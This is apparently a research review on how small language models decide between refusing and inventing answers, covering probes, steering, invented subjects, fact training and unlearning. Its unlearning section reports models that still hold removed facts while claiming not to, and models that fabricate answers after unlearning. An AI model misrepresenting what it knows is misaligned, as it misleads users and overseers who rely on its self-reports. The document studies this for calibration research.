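Researchers could use Cheang and colleagues' four types of fact to run the stricter test that the Karpathy example lacked. They could choose people whose father LLaMA names correctly but whose spouse it gets wrong, and an equal number for whom the reverse is true, then check whether the version trained to refuse declines mainly the sentences it would get wrong.

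## What triggers refusals in Qwen3 and two other small models

Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse, using questions they chose. Developers usually train refusals into chat models before release, and outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour what triggers the refusals. Kazei tried to do this for Qwen3-1.7B and repeated parts of the work on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

### Separating recent questions from unknown ones

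A simple way to test whether a model knows its limits is to mix questions about well-known facts with questions about events from after its training data ended. The model will get most of the first group right and most of the second group wrong, so the questions about recent events are nearly the same as the questions it can't answer. A model that refuses whenever a question contains "2025" will therefore do well on the test, and a probe that detects the year will seem to detect whether the model knows the answer.

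Kazei's benchmark, ConfabQA, therefore includes obscure questions about older facts among its 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. One asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in the training data, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently names another actor. A model could decline such a question by detecting that it doesn't know the answer, but not by reacting to a recent date.

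| Questions | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, well known | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Older, obscure | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| Recent | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Qwen3-1.7B refused none of the obscure questions, although it got two thirds of them wrong. It also rarely refused questions from two public sets that don't focus on recent events. On PopQA, whose questions are made from Wikidata facts, it answered about 16% of the 2,264 questions correctly and refused 39. On TriviaQA, it answered about 27% of the 2,242 questions correctly and refused 28.

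This model therefore seems to refuse almost only when a question has a recent date, though a recent date doesn't always make it refuse. More than half of the model's 95 correct answers to recent questions were in science, where it had apparently picked up later news about companies such as OpenAI and SpaceX.

The evidence about dates is still indirect because Kazei compared different questions instead of changing only the year in the same question. Of the 488 recent questions, 330 came from files written to elicit refusals, so they may share other cues. An automated check also found 107 "recent" questions whose answers were already true before the stated cutoff.

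It is also unclear how many of the 147 replies are really refusals. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers. When asked who was US attorney general in February 2025, it replied that there was none and graded this as a refusal. It also denied that Ridley Scott had made a sequel to *Gladiator*, but graded that as a wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded all the answers with web search and classified 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers.

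The wording of the refusals does not reliably show what the model knows. Most begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", but others give the cutoff as 2024. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding where a model's training data ends, reports that models may state a cutoff that is too early and still invent events from long after their training.

### What the question's text can't predict

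Kazei tested how much of the choice between refusing and inventing an answer can be predicted from the question, using only questions that a model had refused or got wrong. A linear probe used the hidden state at the end of the question to predict which had happened. The control was the best of four classifiers that used only features of the question, such as word counts and expected difficulty.

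| Model and questions | Best text-only classifier | Probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, all | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B, recent only | 77.4% | 87.0% | 9.6 points |
| Gemma 2 2B, all | 67.6% | 83.9% | 16.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, all | 93.6% | 95.8% | 2.2 points |

The result for recent questions is the most useful because all of them have the date cue, so the cue can't explain why Qwen refused only some of them. Llama's gain is no larger than the variation between test splits. But Llama refused 475 of the 487 recent questions it failed, so a probe had little room to improve on a classifier that always predicted a refusal, which would already be right about 92% of the time.

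The probes' advantage over the text classifiers is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. The best probes for Qwen and Llama read the last layer, where an upcoming refusal must show up whatever its cause. The text classifiers are also simple, so part of the advantage could come from wording cues that the classifiers missed. Seo and colleagues' question-only control has the same weakness. With Gemini's grades instead of Qwen's, the probe's advantage over word counts fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points.

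To see what the Qwen probe had learned, Kazei treated its weights as a direction and passed them through the model's output layer, which shows the words that direction makes more likely. The top ten words were all versions of "as". The same method gave words such as "Regret" and "Alas" in Gemma, and "I" and "Given" in Llama. Each probe seems to detect the opening words of a refusal its model is about to give.

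Hidden states were much less useful for predicting whether Qwen would answer correctly. They beat the best text-only classifier by 2.4 points across all 784 questions, but did 2.5 points worse than it on the obscure older questions, where a self-knowledge signal would be most valuable.

### Changing the first word

Kazei then steered Qwen3-1.7B along the refusal direction, using a probe fitted only on recent questions. Kazei applied the steering once, at the last position of the prompt and after the last layer, and the model wrote the rest of its reply without further steering. The table gives the results for 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, 30 it had refused and 30 it had answered correctly. The strengths are multiples of the average length of the hidden state, and negative values steer away from refusal.

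| Original reply and what happened | −1.2 | −0.3 | None | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: began with a refusal phrase | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong: became a refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refused: still a refusal | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refused: became a wrong answer | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct: began with a refusal phrase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
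| Correct: still correct | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

The strongest push made every wrong answer begin like a refusal, but only 30% of them became refusals. For example, when asked who directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), Qwen originally named Luis Llosa. After the push, it began with "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez. When Qwen had originally answered correctly, about half the time it opened with a refusal phrase and then still gave the right answer.

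If the direction represented ignorance and the rest of the model used it to judge whether an answer was available, steering along it should stop the model from answering, but it turned only 30% of the wrong answers into refusals. Kazei also made the model start its reply with "As" without changing its hidden state, and 37% of the wrong answers became refusals. Starting with "No" gave 27%. With only 30 questions, neither figure is clearly different from the steering result. Kazei concludes that the direction controls the opening of the reply and not the knowledge behind it.

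That conclusion is right for this direction, but the experiment's design made it almost inevitable. A push after the last layer can directly change only the first word. When the model writes later words, attention uses what the layers computed before the push, so the push affects those words only through the first one. Steering the model to begin with "As" therefore has to give essentially the same reply as making it begin with "As". The experiment could not have detected a representation of ignorance in an earlier layer, and Kazei leaves pushes at earlier layers to future work.

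When Qwen is forced to begin its answer with "As", it still refuses the questions it normally refuses, but it invents answers to most of the others. The first word alone therefore doesn't determine whether Qwen refuses. Something else distinguishes the two groups of questions, and it could be a sign that Qwen lacks the fact or a feature of the question that appeared alongside refusals in training.

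Pushing Qwen away from refusal at the strongest setting turned 23 of its 30 refusals into wrong answers and two into correct ones, while five remained refusals. Qwen was therefore right on 8% of the 25 questions it now answered, compared with 28% of the recent questions it answered without the push. This is weak evidence that Qwen tends to refuse questions it is especially likely to get wrong, even among recent ones. The numbers are very small, though, and subject could explain the gap, since Qwen was right on 42% of recent science questions and 7% of recent cinema questions.

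An arbitrary disturbance would probably not have had these effects. As controls, Kazei tried three random directions of the same length and a probe fitted to shuffled labels. A push of −0.3 along any of the controls left at least 29 of the 30 refusals as refusals, compared with 12 for the real direction. Pushes of up to +0.9 along the controls turned at most 13% of the wrong answers into refusals. At −1.2, however, one random direction turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers, so the strongest pushes can have an effect because of their size alone.

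### Several directions for one opening

Two other directions triggered refusals more often than the probe's. Kazei found a sparse-autoencoder feature that makes "as" more likely, and computed a third direction by directly maximising the probability of a refusal phrase. At 0.3 times the length of the hidden state, the probe's direction made 35% of 201 wrong answers begin with a refusal phrase, compared with 91% for the feature and 100% for the computed direction. The feature is nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction, at 81 degrees.

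The feature was active for every refusal but also for 49% of the wrong answers, so it is a poor predictor of whether Qwen will refuse. A feature associated with apologies was active for 97% of the refusals, but steering with it never produced an apology, so a feature that identifies refusals well may do little to cause them.

The same search found no feature that marked invented answers. The features most typical of wrong answers concerned topics such as awards. Kazei infers that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and refuses only when something marks the question, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default. The failure to find a feature for invented answers supports this only weakly, because the autoencoder captured only half the variation in these hidden states and could have missed one. Stronger evidence is that the model almost never refused questions from PopQA and TriviaQA.

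Gemma 2 2B gives a fairer test of whether a refusal direction affects more than the first word, because Kazei steered it at layer 19 of 26 and later layers could respond to the change. Adding the direction at 0.3 and 0.9 times the state's length turned 30% and 40% of the wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Subtracting it at the same strengths left at least 26 of 30 refusals in place. The direction can cause refusals in Gemma, but Gemma seems able to refuse without it. Kazei reports no tests with forced openings for Gemma, so the direction may still have worked mainly through the first word.

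A much larger push, six times the state's length, raised the figure to 87%. But a push of the same size in the opposite direction also turned 40% of the wrong answers into refusals, and some replies began with stray words in Cyrillic script or French. In Llama, the pushes were up to eight times the state's length and changed behaviour in similar ways in either direction, so they provide little evidence about what causes its refusals.

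Studies that include safety refusals also suggest that steering a model towards refusal can change the wording of a refusal without isolating the reason for it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that directions for different kinds of refusal had broadly similar effects on how often a model refused, and differed more in their effects on the style of the refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) computed one direction for refusals from lack of knowledge and another for safety refusals. Steering with either generally made models refuse questions they would otherwise have answered. In a matched pair of prompts, steering with the part specific to knowledge made the model cite a lack of information, while the part specific to safety made it cite safety. So a steered model may say that it lacks information about something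 it knows.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the directions inside a model for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety overlap only in part. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, removing a safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused 30% to 50% of the questions in groups that had other problems, such as missing information.

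### Llama refuses without a recent date

Llama 3.2 3B behaves very differently from Qwen on ordinary questions. It refused 63% of PopQA questions and 31% of TriviaQA questions. Kazei's published percentages also imply that it refused 25 of the 57 older ConfabQA questions that it did not answer correctly. A rule based only on recent dates can't explain these refusals.

The wording of the question doesn't explain Llama's refusals well either. On equal numbers of refused and answered PopQA questions, the best text-only classifier predicted refusals with 66.0% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the probe. On TriviaQA, the figures were 64.8% and 90.2%. Like Qwen's probes, though, these may detect the opening of a refusal without detecting its cause.

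Llama's hidden states also contained more information about whether it would be right. Probes on those states beat the best text-only classifier by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Refusals were counted as failures, so the probes could succeed partly by predicting refusals. But when Kazei left out every question that Llama had refused, the gains were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. Size doesn't explain the difference between the families, since the gain for the larger Qwen3-4B was only 5.8 points on PopQA.

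Kazei next took correctness probes fitted on one of the three question sets and tested them on the other two without refitting. The table gives their average accuracy relative to always predicting the more common outcome.

| Model | Same question set | Other question sets | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 points | +15.2 points | 81% |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 points | −7.0 points | None |
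| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 points | −1.2 points | None |

The failures may partly come from each probe's threshold for predicting a correct answer. One Gemma probe was only 38% accurate on PopQA, where always predicting failure would have been about 80% accurate. A probe can score this badly if it predicts too many correct answers, even if it ranks the questions sensibly. AUROC would distinguish a bad threshold from bad ranking, but the transfer results use accuracy.

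Llama's successful transfer may also partly reflect refusals. The transfer tests count refusals as failures, and Llama refused about 500 of the 544 ConfabQA questions it failed, so a probe that only detected an upcoming refusal would do very well there. The test that left out refusals used probes fitted and tested on the same question set, so it doesn't show how much of the transfer would remain without refusals.

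Llama's PopQA probe was 94.0% accurate on ConfabQA, where recent events account for most of the failures. Its ConfabQA probe was only 79.8% accurate on PopQA, below the 87.3% from always predicting failure. A probe trained on ConfabQA can rely heavily on dates, which are little help on PopQA. The PopQA probe must have used something else that also applied to recent events. A signal for unfamiliar subjects would fit, since Llama's training data contained little about either obscure people or films released after its training.

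### Llama 3's training in factuality

Kazei suggests that Llama's refusals and its more general correctness signal both come from how Meta trained it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a stage in which Meta tested what the model knew and generated refusals for questions it consistently got wrong. Like R-Tuning, this ties the training examples to the model's own errors, so it may strengthen any internal signal that predicts those errors.

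The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the three families differ in their data, design and much of their training. The Llama 3 report covers models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, but not Llama 3.2 3B, which came later. Kazei also writes that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar, which is not quite true of Gemma. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report, mentions training data that encourages "hedging, and refusals to minimize hallucinations" and says including it improved factuality.

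The difference may depend on which model's gaps in knowledge the training refusals reflected. A larger model wrote most of the synthetic replies used to train Gemma 2. If it also wrote the refusals, they may have been given to questions that the larger model couldn't answer, or that it predicted a small model couldn't answer. A small model trained on such examples would be more likely to learn to refuse certain kinds of questions, whether or not it could answer them. The Gemma 2 report doesn't give enough detail to check this. A researcher could test it by training one copy of a base model on refusals matched to its own gaps and another on refusals written by a larger model.

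These results all come from one author's experiments with models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and Qwen3-1.7B graded all the models' answers. The steering results are especially imprecise, because nine refusals out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 49%.

### Components that favour answering or declining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, searched an earlier part of the computation in larger models. They tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. Half the questions were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the accompanying passage doesn't contain it, or the researchers had removed a document needed to work it out.

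For each question, they computed a margin just before the reply:

Δ = (highest score of any other word) − (highest score of any declining word)

The declining words were 17 openings such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown". A negative margin predicts that the model will decline, and the sign matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. Natural openings therefore predict the rest of a reply much better than the openings Kazei imposed on Qwen. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it predicted an answer for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

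Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into contributions from each attention head and feed-forward network, then looked for the components that mattered most.

1. They multiplied the output of each candidate component by a gate, a number between 0 and 1.
2. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
3. They continued the training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate.
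4. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open.

The researchers' "commit-abstain circuit" made up between 2% and 12% of each model's components. About a quarter of these were feed-forward networks and the rest were attention heads. The components that promoted committing to an answer tended to be in earlier layers. On average, contributions in favour of answering built up over the first 80% of the layers, even for questions that the model then declined.

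This broadly agrees with Kazei's account of Qwen3-1.7B, in which the model answers by default and the refusal appears in late layers. But a model's next-word prediction is normally settled in late layers, whether or not it refuses, so a late change in the scores of particular words doesn't show that the reason for the change arose late.

The names of the two groups are also misleading. The gates respond to whether a component favours answering more on one kind of question than on the other. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that always favours answering, but does so more strongly on unanswerable questions, and so counts as abstention-promoting.

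Removing the commitment-promoting components switched 31.7% of all decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also lowered the average AUROC of the margin by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing random components. So these components seem mainly to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart. Removing the abstention-promoting components also produced more answers on average, but in four of the ten models it produced more refusals.

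Strengthening the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more often. With these components at up to three times their normal strength, the models wrongly declined 21% of answerable questions instead of 32%, but wrongly answered 42% of unanswerable ones instead of 30%. Strengthening the other group had the reverse effect. Since half the questions were unanswerable, the overall error rate stayed at about 31% in both cases. The models changed how readily they declined but did not get better at choosing which questions to decline, much like the models in Thakur and colleagues' test of abstention training on Minecraft questions.

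Reading the components worked better than strengthening them. A small network trained on their contributions was right 81.4% of the time about whether to answer, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. It also beat the margin by about seven points on two question sets it wasn't trained on. The models therefore contain information about answerability that their replies don't fully use, as in the earlier experiments on SelfAware. The network was not compared with a classifier that reads only the question and passage, so some of that information may be easy to find in the text.

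Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. Their circuit may help a model detect that a passage lacks the answer, but not respond at all when the model cannot recall who won an award in 1968. Measuring the same components on ConfabQA's obscure older questions would test this directly.

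## Invented subjects and deliberately removed facts

The questions a model refuses usually differ from the ones it answers in topic, date and wording, as well as in whether the model knows the answer. Researchers can avoid some of these differences by constructing the cases themselves. They can keep the same model and change the question, for example by asking about people who don't exist, or they can change what the model knows and ask exactly the same question before and after.

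A model has no facts about an invented subject. If its refusals depend on a reliable check of whether it has the relevant fact, it should refuse every question about that subject. If it imitates refusals, it should refuse some kinds of question more often than others, because some kinds were paired with refusals more often in training.

Changing the model's knowledge is the stronger test. Suppose a model declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, and a researcher then trains it on documents saying that he plays tennis. The model should now answer if it had refused because it knew it lacked the fact, but it should go on refusing if it was imitating refusals. Removing a fact should turn an answer into a refusal if the model has self-knowledge. No cue in the wording of the question can explain either change. But the new documents also make Batkin's name familiar, so the researcher should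 ask about something they left out, such as his birthplace, to check whether familiarity alone makes the model answer.

### Musicians, athletes and companies that don't exist

Lu, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four chat models about 6,000 invented subjects, 1,000 for each of six relations (kinds of fact, such as the instrument a musician plays). They built the names from lists of ordinary first names and surnames, company words, and country-like syllables. They told the models to answer with a single short phrase. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each reply as a refusal or an invented answer, and its labels matched human labels on all 200 replies checked.

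The table shows how often each model invented an answer. In all other cases it refused.

| Question about an invented subject | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musician's instrument | 100% | 46% | 92% | 100% |
| Athlete's sport | 99% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Company's headquarters | 92% | 46% | 98% | 98% |
| Country's official language | 33% | 12% | 37% | 51% |
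| Father's first name | 0% | 12% | 6% | 44% |
| Company's chief executive | 1% | 3% | 7% | 28% |

Lu and colleagues explain the differences by how a model stores each relation. They call a relation linear if roughly the same change to the hidden state leads from any subject to its answer. To measure this, they took real pairs, such as musicians and their instruments, and computed the average difference **d** between the hidden state for the answer, **o**, and the one for the subject, **s**. They then tested **d** on new pairs:

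linearity = average of [cos(**s** + **d**, **o**) − cos(**s**, **o**)]

The score is high if adding **d** brings the subject's state much closer to the answer's. For Gemma, the score was 0.81 for instruments and 0.44 for chief executives.

On this account, when a relation is linear, the model can produce an answer for any subject, including one it has never seen, so it has trouble detecting that it lacks the fact. When a relation is nonlinear, the model must have memorised each case, and it refuses when it has no memorised answer.

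Across the six relations, the four correlations between linearity and the rate of invention ranged from 0.78 to 0.82. Six points are very few, and three of the correlations narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a larger version with 15 relations and 200 subjects per relation, the correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, and all were significant.

### What else differs between the questions

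A simpler explanation is that some answers are easier to guess, since there are only a few common sports but thousands of possible chief executives. Lu and colleagues tested this with six sets of controls for the range of real answers to each relation. Linearity remained a significant predictor of invention rates with five of them, but not with the effective number of answers, which counts common answers more heavily than rare ones. This number and the choice of model together explained 61% of the variation in invention rates. Adding linearity raised that to 65%, an increase that could be due to chance.

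Guessing can't be the whole explanation, since "John" would be an easy guess for a father's name and Gemma never guessed one. Gemma may have learned to decline questions about the families of private individuals. The judge was told to count replies that called the information private as refusals, so some of these refusals may be about privacy rather than ignorance.

The results also fit mimicry, which predicts much the same table as Lu and colleagues' explanation. The models were more often right about real subjects when the relation was linear. If training replaced a model's wrong answers with refusals, the training data would therefore contain more refusals for nonlinear relations, and the model could learn to refuse those kinds of question whoever they were about.

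Because the models lacked the fact in every case, missing knowledge can't explain why Gemma refused every question about a father and answered every question about an instrument. Unfamiliar names can't easily explain it either, since the names in both groups were similarly ordinary. The models may still have a signal of ignorance that affects refusals only when no easy answer is available.

The instructions had an even larger effect than the relation. These are the average rates of invention over the 15 relations.

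| Model | Told to answer in a short phrase | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

The figures in the last column would be more informative alongside each model's refusal rate, under the same instruction, for real subjects that it knows. The same is true of R-Tuning's refusal rates on unanswerable questions.

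One problem with invented names is that they can look invented, like the misspelled names that activate Gemma 2's unknown-name feature. Gemini rated how fictional each name looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages for the 15 relations ranged from 1.15 to 4.95. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the link with linearity, though 15 relations allow only a rough correction. Other invented names, such as Emily Brown, are so ordinary that many real people have them. A name can also suggest an answer. Qwen placed the invented BlueRidge Group in Roanoke, Virginia, which is near the Blue Ridge Mountains.

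### Teaching a model new facts

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, taught seven models the answers to trivia questions. They asked each model "Can you answer this question correctly?" before and after the training, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Accuracy rose in all seven models, by 2 to 12 points, but the AUROC of the yes-or-no judgement fell in six. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while the AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, which is close to guessing.

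In a more detailed experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, training on 5,000 questions raised accuracy on those questions from 68% to 87%. Accuracy on 1,000 other questions fell from 67% to 55%, yet the model now judged that it could answer almost everything. Along with the facts, it seems to have learned a general habit of answering.

Fu and colleagues then trained the model's judgement on a series of snapshots saved while it was learning. The correct judgement for a question could be "no" in an early snapshot and "yes" in a later one, so the model couldn't predict it from the question's text alone. R-Tuning gives each question a single label, so it doesn't prevent the model from predicting the label that way. Training on snapshots, together with a gentler way of teaching the facts, brought the AUROC on new questions to 0.770.

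The improved judgement still didn't keep up with later changes to the model. When the researchers froze the part trained to judge and taught the rest two more batches of facts, the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754. Among the questions the model answered wrongly, the share it judged it could answer rose from 46% to 75%. The model had become more likely to say it could answer, even though its accuracy on these test questions had hardly changed.

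These are answers to a direct question about ability, and a model may behave differently when someone asks for the fact itself. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured actual refusals. They taught Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B one of three sets of new facts, two invented and one from 2025 news, then asked unrelated questions that neither model could answer. After ordinary fine-tuning of all their weights, both models learned the new facts perfectly but declined none of the unanswerable questions, though they had reliably declined such questions before. R-Tuning kept only 0% to 19% of the refusals.

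Shen and colleagues' method, SEAT, makes two changes to ordinary fine-tuning. It freezes a random 80% of the model's weights. It also replaces the subject of each training example with an invented name and penalises the model if its predictions for that name differ from those of the original model. Models trained with SEAT still learned the facts and declined at least 95% of the unanswerable questions, though some of those questions contain obvious cues, such as the word "imaginary".

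A better test used the two invented sets of facts, PISTOL and TOFU. Models trained on one set answered its questions almost perfectly and declined 91% to 96% of the questions from the other. So a model trained on PISTOL answered the same PISTOL questions that a model trained on TOFU declined. The wording of the questions can't explain this difference, because both models saw the same text, so the refusals must depend on something the models had learned.

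A model could still pass the test just by recognising names, because the penalty for invented names trains it to treat a name from its new training data differently from a similar name that wasn't in that data.

Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, came closer to separating a familiar subject from a known fact. They taught three models 542 facts about invented events between 2030 and 2035, such as typhoons and football tournaments. They then asked 258 questions the models should decline, some about other future events and the rest about details left out of the training, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane the training had described.

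| Model | Declined before training | After training on the events | After training on the events and general examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

With the general examples included, Llama correctly answered 74% of the answerable questions about the new events and declined 83% of the unanswerable ones. However, 40% of the training examples about the events taught the models to decline, including when a question asked for a very specific detail. A model could therefore learn to decline questions that are too specific. The published percentages also combine questions about missing details with questions about unfamiliar events, so they don't show how well the models handled a missing fact about a familiar event.

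### When one change alters many facts

Zheng and colleagues invented future events because changing an established fact creates contradictions. If a model learns that the United Kingdom is in Oceania, what it should say about British teams in the European football championship is unclear. When they fine-tuned Llama on false versions of well-established facts, it answered only 18% of related questions correctly. A refusal after such an edit might be a response to the contradiction rather than to missing knowledge.

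Teaching a model new facts can damage what it already knows, even if the new facts contradict nothing. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that when a model was fine-tuned on new individuals, its performance on those it had learned about earlier dropped quickly, while the new facts took longer to learn. If a model's refusals change after an update, researchers therefore need to check which other facts it gained or lost.

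### Removing knowledge

Unlearning is training that tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model while preserving the rest. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether models admit ignorance after unlearning hazardous biology. With RMU, the method they judged best overall, the refusal rate on questions about the removed material fell from 1.85% to 1.36%. The model mostly made up answers instead.

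This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because the original model hardly ever refused and so may have had no habit of admitting ignorance for the missing knowledge to trigger. Both refusal rates are also lower than the error rate of the researchers' phrase-matching program, which mistakes 2.3% of ordinary answers for refusals. RMU also pushes the model's hidden states for the removed material towards a random direction. This doesn't restore the state the model was in before it learned the material, and it may disrupt any signal of unfamiliarity as well.

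Some models trained to forget facts still know them but give stock replies saying they don't. A high refusal rate after unlearning is therefore not enough to show that a model recognizes that it lacks the facts, especially if that training included refusals.

Gu and colleagues also found false admissions of ignorance in multiple-choice tests. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and models that had unlearned by a different method, which makes the original answers less likely, often chose it. When the researchers replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, the models chose the fifth option at similarly high rates. When the extra option appeared in random positions, one of these models chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the weather sentence 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The models had been avoiding the first four options regardless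 of the fifth option's text. The same replacement would be a useful control for the experiments on GPT-4o and Gemma 3, in which abstaining was always option 5.

### Teaching two copies different facts

A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a chat model on different facts about the same 200 invented people, each with a father and a spouse. Copy A would learn the fathers of the first hundred and the spouses of the second hundred, and copy B would learn the reverse. Every name would appear equally often in both copies' training data, and this training data would contain no refusals. The researcher would then ask both copies, in ordinary conversation, to name each person's father and spouse.

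If refusals depend on the text of the question, both copies should refuse the same questions. If they depend on familiarity with the name, both copies should answer nearly everything, since every name is now familiar. Only a check for the particular fact would make each copy answer the 200 questions whose answers it had learned and decline the 200 whose answers only the other copy had learned. The facts withheld from each copy would supply unknown facts about familiar names, which were scarce in the 1,000-question example.

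The main practical difficulty is that teaching the facts could erase the habit of refusing, as ordinary fine-tuning did in Shen and colleagues' experiments. SEAT's penalty for invented names would prevent much of this, but it would also train the model to rely on names. Freezing most of the weights without that penalty may be enough. Llama trained this way in their experiments still declined 81% of the unanswerable questions.

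## Games in which a model can pass a question on or answer again

Ordinary fine-tuning can remove a model's habit of saying "I don't know", and a model that does say it may only be repeating it from training. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested models with two games that avoid the phrase. In one, a model can pass a question to a teammate. In the other, it has to replace an earlier answer that it can't see. Training is unlikely to have covered either response, so a model that has only memorised when to say "I don't know" probably has no examples to copy.

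### Monkeys that could decline a memory test

The games are based on experiments with animals, which can't report that they have forgotten something. Hampton reviews several of these experiments in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, including his own from 2001 with rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw an image on a touchscreen, waited, and then had to pick the same image out of four. On two thirds of the trials, the monkey could choose to take or decline the test at the end of the wait. On the rest, as Templer (2009) explains in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a favourite reward and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining always earned a less attractive reward. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the ones they had to take, so they tended to decline when their memory was poor.

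An animal could do this without monitoring its memory. In an earlier experiment, a dolphin had to tell a 2,100 Hz tone from lower ones, and could press a third paddle to get an easy trial. It pressed this paddle mostly for tones close to 2,100 Hz, the hard ones, but it may just have learned that those tones rarely led to a reward. Hampton calls such cues public, because an onlooker could use them just as well, and contrasts them with private access to one's own memory. Question-side cues differ from model-side signals in much the same way.

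Transfer tests can separate the two. A dolphin that had only learned to avoid certain tones would have to learn again which to avoid in a new range. Hampton's monkeys saw new images every day, so they could not have learned which images to avoid. On some trials Hampton showed no image at the start, so the monkeys had nothing to remember, and they overwhelmingly declined the test. They also declined more often after longer waits.

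The monkeys had to decide whether to answer or decline before the four images appeared. When an animal can answer or decline at the same moment, it may decline only because no answer attracts it strongly, which Hampton calls response competition. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that simple learned associations can't fully explain the results in primates. They add that it remains difficult to tell an animal that is uncertain from one that knows it is uncertain.

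Ackerman borrowed the option to decline from Hampton's experiment with monkeys, but used ordinary benchmark questions and varied the response, whereas Hampton kept the response the same and varied the images and what the monkeys could remember. A new response rules out the possibility that the model is repeating a memorised phrase, but the model could still be relying on a learned idea of which questions are hard. A model that has learned to express doubt about obscure subjects can probably follow instructions well enough to pass those questions to a teammate instead.

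### The Delegate Game

The Delegate Game has four steps.

1. The model answers every question in a baseline test, with no option to delegate.
2. It then sees a record of 50 other questions, which shows its own answers and whether a teammate got each one right. The teammate is fictional, so Ackerman can set how good it is.
3. For each new question, the model either answers or passes it to the teammate. Its goal is to get as many correct answers as possible for the team.
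4. Ackerman compares these choices with the model's results in the baseline test.

Kumaran and colleagues told models how confident they had to be to answer, but in the Delegate Game the model has to work out for itself when delegating would help.

Ackerman tested 16 models that six companies released between February 2024 and August 2025, and ran two of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The questions were 447 graduate-level multiple-choice science problems from GPQA and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of the science set and a multiple-choice version of the factual set. In the baseline test, the models averaged 48% on multiple choice and 23% on short answers.

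Some models declined short-answer questions in the baseline test, usually citing a lack of knowledge. Ackerman left these cases out and doesn't count them as evidence of introspection. The game therefore doesn't directly test the refusals that a user would see, and models may be less likely to admit ignorance on the questions that remain.

The main measure is the partial correlation between getting a question right in the baseline test and choosing to answer it in the game. This is what remains of the correlation after removing what a set of control variables can predict. For the science questions, the controls included the subject and human experts' rating of the question's difficulty. For the factual questions, they included the topic and the type of answer, such as a number. Ackerman also controlled for the question's length and the share of its characters that aren't letters.

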